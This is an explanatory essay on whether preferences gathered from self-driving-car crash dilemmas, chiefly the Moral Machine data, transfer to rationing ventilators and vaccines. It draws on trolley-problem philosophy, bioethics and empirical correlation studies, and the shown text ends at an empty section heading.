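# Do moral judgments about unavoidable car crashes carry over to how AI systems should allocate scarce resources?

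## What crash dilemmas and rationing decisions ask people to decide

In a crash dilemma, a vehicle cannot avoid killing someone, and a respondent says who should die. An allocation decision determines who receives a scarce good, such as a ventilator, an organ or a vaccine dose. In both cases, not everyone can live, and someone has to decide whose life takes priority.

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a crash dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes suddenly fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. For an allocation decision in *Which factors should be included in triage?*, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) asked 763 UK residents to imagine being a doctor in an intensive care unit with one ventilator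 and two patients who will probably die without it. One patient is 55 and the other 82, and they have the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy. Respondents could treat either patient or toss a coin, and most chose to treat the younger patient.

Someone who spares the boy in the car may also favour the 55-year-old in the hospital, but not necessarily. This matters in practice because Awad and colleagues offered the strongest preferences in their crash data as building blocks for "universal machine ethics", which covers much more than cars. If judgments about crashes predict what people accept when doctors ration ventilators or health agencies ration vaccines, that very large dataset could inform many kinds of machine. Otherwise, a system that learned its values from crashes could be wrong about what people want elsewhere.

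### From the trolley problem to the self-driving car

Crash dilemmas descend from the trolley problem, the best-known sacrificial dilemma (a scenario in which harming a few people would save more). The philosopher Philippa Foot first formulated it in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), a paper on medical ethics. Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name in 1976. She asked why a driver may turn a trolley away from five people and towards one, when a surgeon may not cut up one healthy person to save five patients. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander who had not been steering the trolley. The puzzle therefore compared a vehicle with a hospital from early on, but the surgeon's case is not an allocation decision, because the organs belong to a living person rather than to a supply waiting to be distributed.

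Psychologists mostly use two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway railway car is heading for five people, and a man beside the track can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, the man stands on a bridge above the track next to a large person. If he pushes that person onto the rails, the body will slow the car and the five will live. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, presented both versions to 70,000 volunteers online. Averaged across countries, 81% of volunteers would sacrifice the one person in Switch and 51% would in Footbridge, and the share was higher for Switch in every country. The volunteers were far from representative of the world's population (about a third were young, college-educated men), but the gap between the two versions is one of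 the more consistent findings in the field.

Switch and Footbridge both trade one life for five, but approval is 30 percentage points lower for Footbridge. In that version, the one death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and saving them also requires physical force against the victim. A preference for saving more lives therefore depends on how those lives are saved, even between two similar railway scenarios.

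Self-driving cars gave the old puzzle a practical use. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) point out that human drivers react fast and on impulse in an emergency, but programmers can fix a car's response in advance. Someone therefore has to choose that response. Awad and colleagues argued in 2018 that the choice needs public agreement no matter how rare such crashes are, because people who reject the rules will not buy the cars or tolerate them on the road. Earlier surveys had tested one to three preferences at a time, such as whether to spare many people over few or the young over the old. Combining a dozen preferences produces millions of possible scenarios, too many for an ordinary survey.

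### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in June 2016. Visitors see two pictures of the same imminent accident, one for each course the car could take, and click on the outcome they think the car should choose. Each group at risk has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

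Each session presents 13 dilemmas. Twelve test the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each trait. The thirteenth is entirely random. In the twelve, the software also randomises which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The six traits and three circumstances yield about 26 million distinct dilemmas. By publication, the site had gathered 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

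The design is a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between profiles with randomly varied traits, so that each trait's effect on the choice can be estimated. The calculation is simple in outline. Every dilemma supplies two observations, one per group, and each observation has the value 1 if the respondent spared the group and 0 if not. To find the effect of age, the analyst takes the share of younger groups that respondents spared and subtracts the share of older groups that they spared:

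effect of age = P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older)

Younger groups were as likely as older ones to be in the car, to be crossing legally or to lie in the path of a swerve. Those circumstances therefore cancel out on average, leaving the effect of age alone, which is called the average marginal component effect. The method assumes that an answer does not depend on where a dilemma falls in the session or on which side of the screen an outcome appears. It also needs some adjustments. Passengers cannot jaywalk, for example, so Awad and colleagues compared them with pedestrians only in scenarios without traffic signals.

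For age the effect was 0.49. Each dilemma about age set a younger group against an older one, so the two shares must add up to 1, and an effect of 0.49 means that respondents spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. Paulo and colleagues list all nine effects, which convert in the same way:

| Preference | Effect | Approximate share sparing the favoured side |
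|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The effect sizes depend partly on the pairings, because women always faced men and the young always faced the old. Awad and colleagues expected that including equally many comparisons between similar groups, such as men against men, would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status but leave the effect of number unchanged. Age and number therefore look almost equal in the table partly because of the design, and the 0.49 for age is not a fixed measure of how much humanity values youth.

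Preferences also varied by country. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, a group that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia showed a much weaker preference for sparing the young, and a group made up largely of Latin American countries showed a stronger one. Individual characteristics mattered less. Among the 492,921 people who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, none of the nine preferences was reversed by age, gender, income, education, politics or religion.

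The respondents were self-selected, and the authors warned policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. Every death in the scenarios was certain, which is seldom true in real crashes. Each dilemma was also a forced choice between the conflicting options, and critics have objected that respondents could not ask for the car to treat both groups equally.

### Three allocation decisions and their competing principles

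Emergency triage means sorting patients when more arrive than staff can treat at once. Emergency rooms ordinarily treat the sickest first. After a disaster, the aim shifts towards saving as many people as possible, which can mean passing over someone who is very unlikely to survive. Ventilator rationing differs because one patient may need the machine for weeks, so doctors must decide both whom to connect and whether to disconnect someone who is not improving. Ventilators must also be allocated between hospitals, and *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* (Palacios-González, Pugh and colleagues, 2021) addresses which hospital should receive newly obtained machines.

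Decisions about who gets vaccines first usually come before anyone is ill, and they concern groups. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* (Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues, 2016) describes a Swiss regulation for influenza pandemics that names three groups eligible for priority: health care workers, people at higher risk of complications, and people who keep services such as energy, food and transport running. Part of the reasoning is instrumental, because a nurse who stays healthy can help others survive.

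The principles behind such rules can lead to different choices in the same case. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, compare saving one 20-year-old, who might live another 60 years, with saving three 70-year-olds, who could live only 10 years each. Treating the three saves the most lives, but treating the 20-year-old saves the most life-years, 60 rather than 30. Helping the worst off favours the 20-year-old if the worst off are those who have had the least life so far, but age is irrelevant if they are those nearest to death. First come, first served depends only on the order of arrival. A lottery ignores all of these considerations, and tossing a fair coin between the two groups would give all four people the same chance of living.

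Persad and colleagues held that no single principle is enough. They rejected sickest first because it considers only how ill people are now, and so passes over patients with a progressive disease who may be worse off later. They rejected first come, first served because it favours people who are well informed and can travel quickly. They combined the other principles into a system that tends to favour younger people. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Emanuel and other colleagues gave related advice, recommending lotteries among patients with a similar prognosis (expected chance of survival or benefit with treatment). In *Pandemic Justice*, the bioethicist Rosamond Rhodes replied that the values behind that advice (maximising benefits, equality, rewarding usefulness and priority to the worst off) contradict one another. National rules also differed. Of the thirteen Covid-19 guidelines that Meier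 (2022) compared in *Systemising triage*, only the Canadian one recommended lotteries, again for patients with similar prognoses, and the Swiss one advised against them.

Allocation principles that conflict in theory do not always conflict in practice. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) used the records of 3,707 hospital admissions in which patients needed a ventilator to simulate a shortage with one machine for every two patients. A lottery kept 36.3% of patients alive. Ranking by a score of organ failure raised that to 38.0%, and ranking by age band, youngest first, raised it to 39.2%. Favouring the young saved the most lives as well as the most life-years, because older patients more often died even with a ventilator. In the hospital records, 93% of patients under 25 survived to leave hospital, against 50% of those over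 85. The difficulty of an allocation decision depends partly on medical facts like these, which crash dilemmas do not include.

The Moral Machine addresses some of these principles but not others. Its dilemmas about number bear directly on saving the most lives. Its dilemmas about age are harder to interpret, since a respondent who spares a child may be counting the years ahead or may think that the child has not yet had a fair share of life. Wilkinson and colleagues could separate the two motives because they told respondents that both patients had the same life expectancy. None of the Moral Machine's nine factors covers differences in prognosis, urgency or time spent waiting.

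### Three senses of transfer

Crash judgments could "carry over" to rationing decisions in three senses. Population-level transfer means that a population's average preferences are the same in both settings. Person-level transfer means that a person's answers in one setting help predict their answers in the other. Predictive transfer means that a model fitted to choices in one setting predicts choices in the other.

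Such a model gives each trait a weight, a number that shows how strongly the trait affects choices. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) includes an example built on the Moral Machine data, with 24 weights for each country. The model multiplies each feature of an outcome by its weight, adds up the results, and predicts that the country will prefer the outcome with the higher total.

In a hypothetical survey, 100 people each answer one crash dilemma and one ventilator question, both a choice between a younger and an older person. Eighty choose the younger person in the crash and 80 choose the younger patient for the ventilator, so population-level transfer is perfect. But 64 of the 80 people who spared the younger person in the crash choose the younger patient, and so do 16 of the 20 who did not. Both shares are 80%, so knowing a person's crash answer does not help predict their ventilator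 answer, and there is no person-level transfer. A model that learned from the crash answers to predict "younger" for everybody would still be right about 80 of the 100 ventilator answers.

The pattern reverses if 80 people again spare the younger person in the crash but only 40, all from among those 80, favour the younger patient. The averages now differ widely, but the crash answer has become informative, because half of those who spared the younger person favour the younger patient and none of the others do. The same model is now right only 40 times out of 100. If the two patients also differ in prognosis, the model has no weight for it, because none of the crash dilemmas included prognosis.

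## Philosophical arguments for and against transfer

A short argument supports carrying judgments about crashes over to decisions about scarce treatment:

1. Crash dilemmas and allocation decisions both trade lives against lives.
2. The people at risk differ in the same traits, such as their age and number.
3. A moral principle should not depend on the setting, so a reason to spare someone on the road is also a reason to save someone in a hospital.
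4. Judgments about crashes should therefore carry over to allocation.

The conclusion is about how people should judge, whereas the three senses of transfer are about how they do judge. If the argument is sound, someone who spares the young in crashes but favours the old for ventilators is being inconsistent, and at least one of those judgments is mistaken. But if the settings differ in a morally relevant way, that person may be consistent, and changing the hospital answers to match the crash answers would introduce an error.

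### Testing the premises

The idea that both settings involve trading some lives against others goes back to the first trolley paper. Foot paired her runaway tram case with a hospital case in which one patient needs the whole supply of a scarce drug and five others could each survive on a fifth of it. She thought the doctor should save the five, just as the driver should steer towards one person rather than five. She explained this by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. On her account, each case sets duties of the same kind against each other, so the choice should depend on the number of people affected. The driver will injure someone on either track and should do the least injury, while the doctor will leave someone without help either way and should help the most people.

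Foot's account therefore supports transfer from the tram case to the scarce drug case, but blocks transfer to the case of a doctor who kills a healthy person to make a life-saving serum from the body. The doctor breaks a negative duty to fulfil a positive one, and the tram case is no guide to that conflict.

Some philosophers deny that even the drug case should be decided by the number of people who can be saved. John Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), proposed tossing a coin, which gives each of the six people an equal chance. Thomson thought it possible, though by no means certain, that Taurek would want the trolley driver to toss a coin too. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon defended saving the greater number without simply adding up lives. They argued that if one person's claim balances another's, a third person's claim should break the tie, because otherwise that person's presence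 would make no difference. This reasoning applies to the trolley case as well as the drug case, so the dispute over numbers is mostly about which judgment is right and less about whether it transfers.

The premise about shared traits is weaker. In trolley cases, everyone at risk is equally innocent. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that Kamm and Antti Kauppinen both consider this a poor model of traffic, where someone whose recklessness caused the danger may fairly bear more of the risk. The Moral Machine does include pedestrians who cross illegally, but a jaywalker has no obvious counterpart among patients waiting for a ventilator. Even a trait that appears in both settings can indicate different things. On the road, age indicates how long a person has lived and might still live, while in an epidemic it can also indicate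 how likely they are to die without a vaccine.

Few people would argue that the setting itself, whether a road or a hospital, matters morally. It is harder to settle whether a trait that matters in one setting must matter equally in the other. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) argues that a property is either morally relevant or not, and that the other relevant properties in a real situation do not make it less so. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) in effect counters that whether a choice extends to a new situation is itself a moral question, since small changes in people's ages, relationships or responsibilities could change the right answer.

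Both could be right, because a trait can be relevant in two settings without carrying the same weight in each. In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan criticised the assumption that each moral factor makes its own fixed contribution, which philosophers can measure in one pair of cases and add to the total in any other. Youth might matter a great deal in choosing between two strangers on a road, but much less in choosing between two patients when one already has a ventilator. The argument for transfer requires the same weights in both settings, and Keeling's point shows only that the same traits are relevant. Whether the weights stay the same depends on how else the settings differ.

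### Killing and failing to save

In one hypothetical case, an ambulance can reach only one of two injured pedestrians in time, a boy or an elderly man. The driver goes to the boy, and the man dies of his injuries. In a second case, the ambulance's brakes fail as it heads towards the boy, and the driver swerves to avoid him and kills the man. The boy lives and the man dies in both cases, but the driver kills someone only in the second.

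Foot held that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians, and a self-driving car could save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing that person. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake instead, even though more people will die. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist.

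Thomson's bystander case makes the difference harder to state as a rule. A bystander who pulls the switch kills one person instead of letting five die. Since this seemed permissible to her, Thomson rejected the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, she later no longer thought she had been right to reject Foot's solution.

A trait such as age could be a fair basis for distributing help without being a fair basis for choosing whom to kill. This could be so even though the car will kill someone on either course and, with one ventilator, someone will go untreated whichever patient the doctor picks. Many people believe that killing an 80-year-old is just as wrong as killing a 20-year-old, a view that Jeff McMahan discussed as the equal wrongness thesis in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). Someone who holds this view can give a ventilator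 to the younger patient, who stands to gain more years, and still object to a car that steers according to age. This is probably the most serious challenge to transferring crash judgments about age, because it applies even when the two people and the two outcomes are the same in both cases.

### Withholding and withdrawing treatment

Suppose two patients arrive together and a doctor connects the younger one to the last ventilator. Now suppose the older patient arrived five days earlier and is already on the ventilator when the younger one comes in. The doctor must disconnect the older patient to save the younger one.

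Many medical ethicists see no moral difference between withholding a treatment and withdrawing it if the patients' needs and prospects are the same. Daniel Sulmasy and Jeremy Sugarman disagreed in *Are Withholding and Withdrawing Therapy Always Morally Equivalent?* (1994). They argued that once effective treatment has begun, the patient has a claim to its continuation that a new arrival lacks. The patient can waive this claim, but it matters when a doctor wants to withdraw the treatment to help somebody else.

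It is also unclear whether the doctor who disconnects a patient kills the patient or lets them die. Foot distinguished two ways of allowing something to happen. One is to not prevent it, as when someone leaves a tap running. The other is to remove an obstacle that was holding it back, as when someone pulls a plug and lets the water out. Withholding a ventilator resembles the first, and disconnecting one resembles the second. McMahan argued in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993) that it also matters who was providing the aid. A doctor who stops treatment may be letting the patient die, whereas an intruder who switches off the same machine kills the patient.

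Crash dilemmas have no close equivalent of a patient who is already receiving the scarce resource. The nearest is a pedestrian who will be safe unless the car swerves. Even if people's answers to crash dilemmas predicted which of two new patients they would treat, those answers would provide little evidence about whether people would withdraw treatment from a patient already receiving it.

### Certain death and changed risk

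In the Moral Machine, every death is certain. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a crash with uncertain outcomes. A truck veers towards a car with five passengers, and the car can escape only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. The car has to estimate the truck's weight and path, the grip of the road and whether the man will step aside. Nyholm and Smids suggest that a significant number of people would reject the swerve if it were certain to kill him, while many might accept it if the chance of his death were 1%. They conclude that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes.

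Keeling replies that a decision under risk still requires a view about how good or bad each outcome would be, and that trolley cases help to supply it. In the standard model of such decisions, the agent lists the situations it might be in, estimates how likely each one is, and compares actions by their expected value:

expected value of an action = sum of (probability of each situation × value of the action's outcome in that situation)

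The values can reflect more than the number of deaths, since an outcome in which the car kills someone can count as worse than one in which it lets someone die. Suppose that killing a pedestrian is ten times as bad as letting a passenger die, and that all five passengers will die unless the car swerves. If each passenger's death counts as 1, staying on course has an expected badness of 5. The expected badness of swerving is 10 if it is certain to kill the pedestrian, 1 if the chance is 10%, and 0.1 if the chance is 1%. The car should therefore stay on course in the first case and swerve in the other two. These verdicts match the pattern that Nyholm and Smids describe, even though only the probabilities differ between the cases.

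The model assumes that a 10% chance of killing someone is a tenth as bad as killing them, but Nyholm and Smids point out that imposing a risk may be wrong even when nobody is hurt. Himmelreich adds that principles for choices under certainty may not extend to choices under uncertainty. He quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who says that of the principles developed from trolley problems, "none can handle the problem of garden-variety risk".

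### How the same weights can favour different people

Even if Keeling is right and the values carry over, the choices may not. In an example with invented numbers, a disease will kill 2% of unvaccinated 80-year-olds and 0.01% of unvaccinated 20-year-olds. A planner has 10,000 vaccine doses, each of which fully protects its recipient and has no effect on anyone else. The planner counts one young life as equal to ten old ones.

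| | 80-year-olds | 20-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without the vaccine | 2% | 0.01% |
| Lives saved by 10,000 doses | 200 | 1 |
| Weight of each life | 1 | 10 |
| Weighted total | 200 | 10 |

This planner gives a 20-year-old's life 10 times the weight of an 80-year-old's, so it spares the 20-year-old in a crash where either person would be equally certain to die if the car took their path. With the same values, it vaccinates 80-year-olds first, because the disease is 200 times as dangerous to them and that outweighs the tenfold difference in weight. The planner would vaccinate the young first only if a young life counted for more than 200 old ones.

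A system that had learned the planner's weights and knew the two risks would distribute the doses correctly, but one that had learned only to prefer younger people would give them to the 20-year-olds and save one person instead of 200. Vaccine priorities also reveal very little about how strongly someone prefers to save the young, because a planner who valued all lives equally would put the old first, and so would one who valued a young life as much as 150 old ones. If survey respondents want older people to get vaccines first, this does not contradict a preference for sparing the young in crashes.

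### Known people and statistical people

The planner in the example does not know which 200 of the 80-year-olds would die. Whether that matters is a separate question from how large the risk is. Foot began her 1967 paper with a related contrast: a country may raise its level of education even if statistics predict that more people will then commit suicide, but it may not kill particular people to help cancer research. Her two cases also differ in whether anyone aims at the deaths, so comparing them cannot show whether knowing who will die matters on its own.

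Johann Frick constructed a closer pair of cases in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a permanent limp. A second gives every child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die and nobody knows which. A third also fails 1,000 children, but doctors know in advance who they are, because their genes make the vaccine useless to them. Although the second and third vaccines lead to about the same number of deaths, Frick argued that choosing the second is permissible because it is a good gamble for every child, while choosing the third is not because it does nothing for 1,000 identifiable children.

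Frick defended a version of contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. On his "ex ante" version, people's objections depend on their prospects before the outcome is known, whereas on an "ex post" version they depend on the losses people end up with. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) leaned towards the ex post version, because it did not discount a burden by the probability that anyone would suffer it.

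The two versions can give different answers in the vaccine example. Ex ante, each 80-year-old stands to lose a 2% chance of survival, which at weight 1 gives a claim of 0.02. Each 20-year-old stands to lose a 0.01% chance, which at weight 10 gives a claim of 0.001. The older person has the stronger claim, so Frick's approach reaches the planner's answer without adding up lives. An ex post theory that compared losses strictly one person at a time would give a young person's death ten times the weight of an older person's and favor vaccinating the young, leaving 200 people to die. Contractualists can avoid this by treating all deaths as comparably serious and letting the number of deaths decide, but they then give up the ten-to-one weight that favored the young person in the crash case.

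Other philosophers have tried to show that knowing who will die matters less, or to explain why people are unlikely to agree about it. Caspar Hare argued in *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016) that one should do what has the best expected result for every individual in a group. Norman Daniels concluded in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012) that reasonable people can differ over whether identified victims deserve priority. He held that a public body needs a fair procedure for deciding, because no argument is likely to settle the matter for everyone.

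The victims in crash dilemmas are only partly identified. They have no names, but they are already on the road, and the respondent can see who will die. Engineers who program a car, however, do not know whom it will endanger. Suppose six people are each equally likely to be in any of six positions, one on the side road and five straight ahead. A rule of saving the five gives each person a five in six chance of survival, compared with one in six under a rule of saving the one. This reasoning supports saving the greater number more than it supports sparing the young, because an 80-year-old already knows that a rule favoring the young will not help them now. Experiments have compared how people respond to identified and unidentified victims, but a difference in responses would not by itself show that people should treat the two groups differently.

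### Standing rules and public institutions

Programming every car to swerve towards the older of two pedestrians, unlike one driver's terrible choice to do so, would expose all older people to a higher risk whenever they go out, and they could know about it in advance. Himmelreich argues that automation turns driving behaviour into a general policy, in which small differences add up to many deaths and injuries. His example concerns ordinary driving rather than crash dilemmas. American courts base damages partly on the income that a victim's dependents have lost, so manufacturers have an incentive to make cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. A rule that made every car do this would discriminate against the poor, even though nobody would object to a single cautious drive through a rich area.

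A standing rule can also make unequal treatment easier to justify. Daniels argued in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988) that age differs from race or sex because everyone who lives long enough passes through each stage of life. A stable rule that favours the young can therefore treat people equally over their whole lives, since today's old people benefited from it when they were young. This defence does not apply to a single crash or to a rule introduced during an emergency, because the people who are now old never benefited from such a rule.

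Nyholm and Smids emphasise that the important decisions about a self-driving car come at the planning stage. Citizens, lawyers, engineers and manufacturers negotiate them, with time to consider anything they think relevant, whereas the person in a trolley case decides alone and on the spot. In this respect, programming a car is more like planning a vaccination campaign than like deciding whether to pull a railway switch. This similarity may not support transfer from the Moral Machine, because its respondents judged single accidents rather than choosing rules. Their answers may not even match the policy that the same people would want for all cars.

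Institutions also have duties that passers-by lack. A hiker with one dose of antivenom who finds two strangers with snakebites may have no obligation beyond helping one of them. A hospital with one dose and the same two patients must be able to justify its choice to both families and apply the same reasons in later cases. Thomson noticed a similar difference between her trolley driver, whom the company has made responsible for everyone's safety, and her bystander, "a private person who just happens to be there". She thought people were right to feel this difference, but she still believed the bystander was morally permitted to turn the trolley.

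Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a self-driving car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if this would impose a risk on others, even assuming that one should divert the trolley. He bases this on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed. If he is right, a judgment about the trolley does not transfer even to a car, and extending it to a hospital, which has still other duties, needs a separate argument.

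### Trolley cases in machine ethics

Philosophers disagree about whether trolley cases should guide machines, and some object that the cases are unrealistic. Himmelreich doubts that a car could often face an unavoidable crash and still control who is harmed. A car moving slowly enough to choose would probably not kill its passengers, and one moving fast enough to kill them may have no time to choose. Keeling replies that an imaginary crash can isolate a factor that matters in real ones, just as the ideal gas law helps explain how real gases behave even though no real gas is ideal. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* similarly argues that lack of realism is not a sufficient objection, and that a critic needs to name the difference that prevents conclusions about trolleys from applying to cars.

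Keeling defends only a limited use of trolley cases. He agrees with Himmelreich that engineers should not feed them into an algorithm that controls a car, partly because a real car would lack information about how many people were involved or how likely each was to survive. He thinks the cases help to identify what makes an action right, which engineers and philosophers can then take into account when they design a system. One of his examples is Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm, which roughly permits a death that results from the event that saves the greater number but forbids a death that is merely a means to saving them.

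Himmelreich also separates two uses of trolley cases. Philosophers compare two similar cases and ask why reactions to them differ, while experimenters usually present cases separately and collect the reactions as data. Keeling defends the first use, and the Moral Machine belongs to the second. Its random variation creates thousands of comparisons, but all of them are between one crash and another. They can therefore show whether age matters more than the number of people in a crash, but not whether either matters less in a hospital.

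LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using judgments about unavoidable crashes as a benchmark, meaning a dataset paired with a measure of a system's performance on it. A score based on matching the majority's answers measures how closely a system agrees with a particular group of people, not how ethical it is. LaCroix calls using dilemmas as benchmarks a category mistake, because philosophers design dilemmas to have no clear solution. A thought experiment supports the conditional claim that if people have certain intuitions, then a particular principle explains them.

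Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, make a related objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is". They accept that a culture's preferences can be summarized, but argue that the summary cannot show that the preferences are right. Adding the premise that machines should reflect human values does not help, they say, because people often behave badly and whole societies have condoned slavery. They also point out that the Moral Machine left out race and ethnicity. This kept one kind of prejudice out of the data, but it was an ethical decision by the designers, and it left the data an inaccurate record of the culture.

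The Moral Machine's creators have given more than one account of what their data are for. LaCroix reports that Edmond Awad described the original purpose as purely descriptive. But before the main results appeared, Awad and two co-authors had joined other researchers in proposing a way to automate ethical decisions by combining people's votes. Kim and colleagues observe that this proposal described the resulting decisions as "credible" but did not explicitly call them ethical.

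The argument from public acceptance, which Awad and colleagues made in 2018, falls between the two sides. Nyholm quotes their conclusion that anyone who designs ethics for AI must be "at least cognizant of public morality". This conclusion does not require the majority to be right. Himmelreich goes further and considers the whole problem political, because a society with deep moral disagreements needs a compromise its members can live with. Keeling agrees that the rules must be acceptable to the public, but he denies that this is sufficient, since a population could agree on immoral rules.

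The strongest reason for consulting crash data is to learn what the public would accept, which does not require settling what is right. But the data are evidence of acceptance only in the setting researchers studied. People who would accept a car that spares children may not accept a hospital that puts children first, so a health agency would still have to find out what they think about hospitals.

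## Do the same people answer both kinds of question alike?

Testing whether judgments carry over within a person requires asking the same people both kinds of question and checking whether their answers to one help predict their answers to the other. The studies that come closest used trolley problems instead of self-driving cars and paired them with medical questions about vaccine trials or ventilators.

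### Two Norwegian studies

Dahl and Oftedal gave a questionnaire to 75 members and staff of research ethics committees and analysed 68 of the responses (*Trolly dilemmas fail to predict ethical judgment in a hypothetical vaccination context*, 2018). People who vet medical research might be unusually cautious about it, so Oftedal, Ravn and Dahl repeated the test with 124 nurses training in specialties such as intensive care and anaesthesia (*No Correlation Between Ethical Judgment in Trolley Dilemmas and Vaccine Scenarios*, 2020).

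The questionnaire had six yes/no items. Three were trolley problems: Switch, Footbridge and Loop. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and only the body of a large man on the side track will stop the trolley. The other three items were about a vaccine against a fictional disease in a fictional African country. Mass vaccination should save thousands of lives, but the vaccine caused fatal heart failure in 3% of laboratory mice. Researchers want to test its safety on 1,000 consenting adults, who will probably not benefit, and will stop the trial if anyone dies. The three versions differ in what the participants receive.

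| Question | Nurses answering yes |
|---|---|
| Should you turn the switch? | 92% |
| Should you push the man off the bridge? | 49% |
| Should you turn the switch in Loop? | 87% |
| Is the trial justified with unpaid volunteers? | 24% |
| Is it justified if participants also get a malaria vaccine? | 23% |
| Is it justified if participants get two years' local salary? | 14% |

The nurses were far more willing to sacrifice someone on a railway than to allow the trials, even though the trial participants had consented and would probably survive. The committee members showed the same pattern. Dahl and Oftedal suggested that people may be willing to trade lives in trolley problems only because the setting is unrealistic.

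To see whether individuals were consistent, Oftedal and colleagues counted each nurse's yes answers to produce a trolley score and a vaccination score, each from 0 to 3. The correlation between the two scores was 0.098 (95% confidence interval −0.089 to 0.285), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the nurses and committee members combined, 181 people in all, it was 0.070 (−0.077 to 0.217). People's answers to the trolley problems barely predicted their views of the trials.

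Oftedal and colleagues offered two explanations. People may have no general leaning for or against sacrificing a few to save many, or they may have one, but other features of the vaccine scenarios, such as consent and uncertainty, outweigh it. In support of the second explanation, they mentioned a study in which trolley answers did correlate with a much simpler choice about whether to take a small bonus from one person and divide it among a group.

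These were questions of research ethics, not rationing. Nobody in the scenarios competes for a dose, and a nurse could reject the paid trial because it tempts poor people into danger, a worry that doesn't arise in the trolley scenarios. The philosopher Heidi Matisonn objected that the scenarios were too different for anyone to expect a correlation. The researchers replied in *Do we need empirical research on the use of trolley dilemmas* (Oftedal, Ravn and Dahl, 2020) that the result was not so obvious. They had a point, since some writers on medical ethics do reason from trolleys to vaccine trials. But Matisonn's objection limits what we can conclude about ventilators, because the scenarios differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference explains the lack of correlation.

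### How much a short questionnaire can hide

Three yes/no questions measure an opinion imprecisely, and random error in either score pulls the observed correlation towards zero. The usual correction is:

correlation between underlying opinions ≈ observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

Oftedal and colleagues measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer the items in a scale consistently. It was 0.60 for the trolley items and 0.55 for the vaccine items, below the commonly recommended 0.7, although they note that this threshold is less suitable for three-item scales. Dividing 0.098 by about 0.574, the square root of 0.60 × 0.55, corrects for the low reliability. The result is 0.17, and the interval widens to about −0.16 to 0.50. The same correction would raise the combined figure from 0.070 to 0.12, with an upper limit near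 0.38, but this slightly overcorrects the combined figure because the committee members' scales were somewhat more reliable.

The correction is rough because it treats both reliabilities as if they were known exactly, but it shows that the nurses' answers are compatible with either no link or a moderate one. If the true correlation were 0.3, the expected correlation between scales this unreliable would be only about 0.17. A study would need roughly 260 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and only 113 nurses completed every item.

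The answers were also bunched at opposite ends. Nearly half the nurses accepted all three trolley sacrifices, and 59% rejected all three trials. With these totals, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.61, even if every nurse who accepted any trial had also accepted every sacrifice. Bunching also lowers the reliabilities, so correcting separately for bunching and low reliability would overcorrect. The Norwegian studies are good evidence against a strong link between the two sets of judgments, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

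### Two kinds of utilitarian thinking

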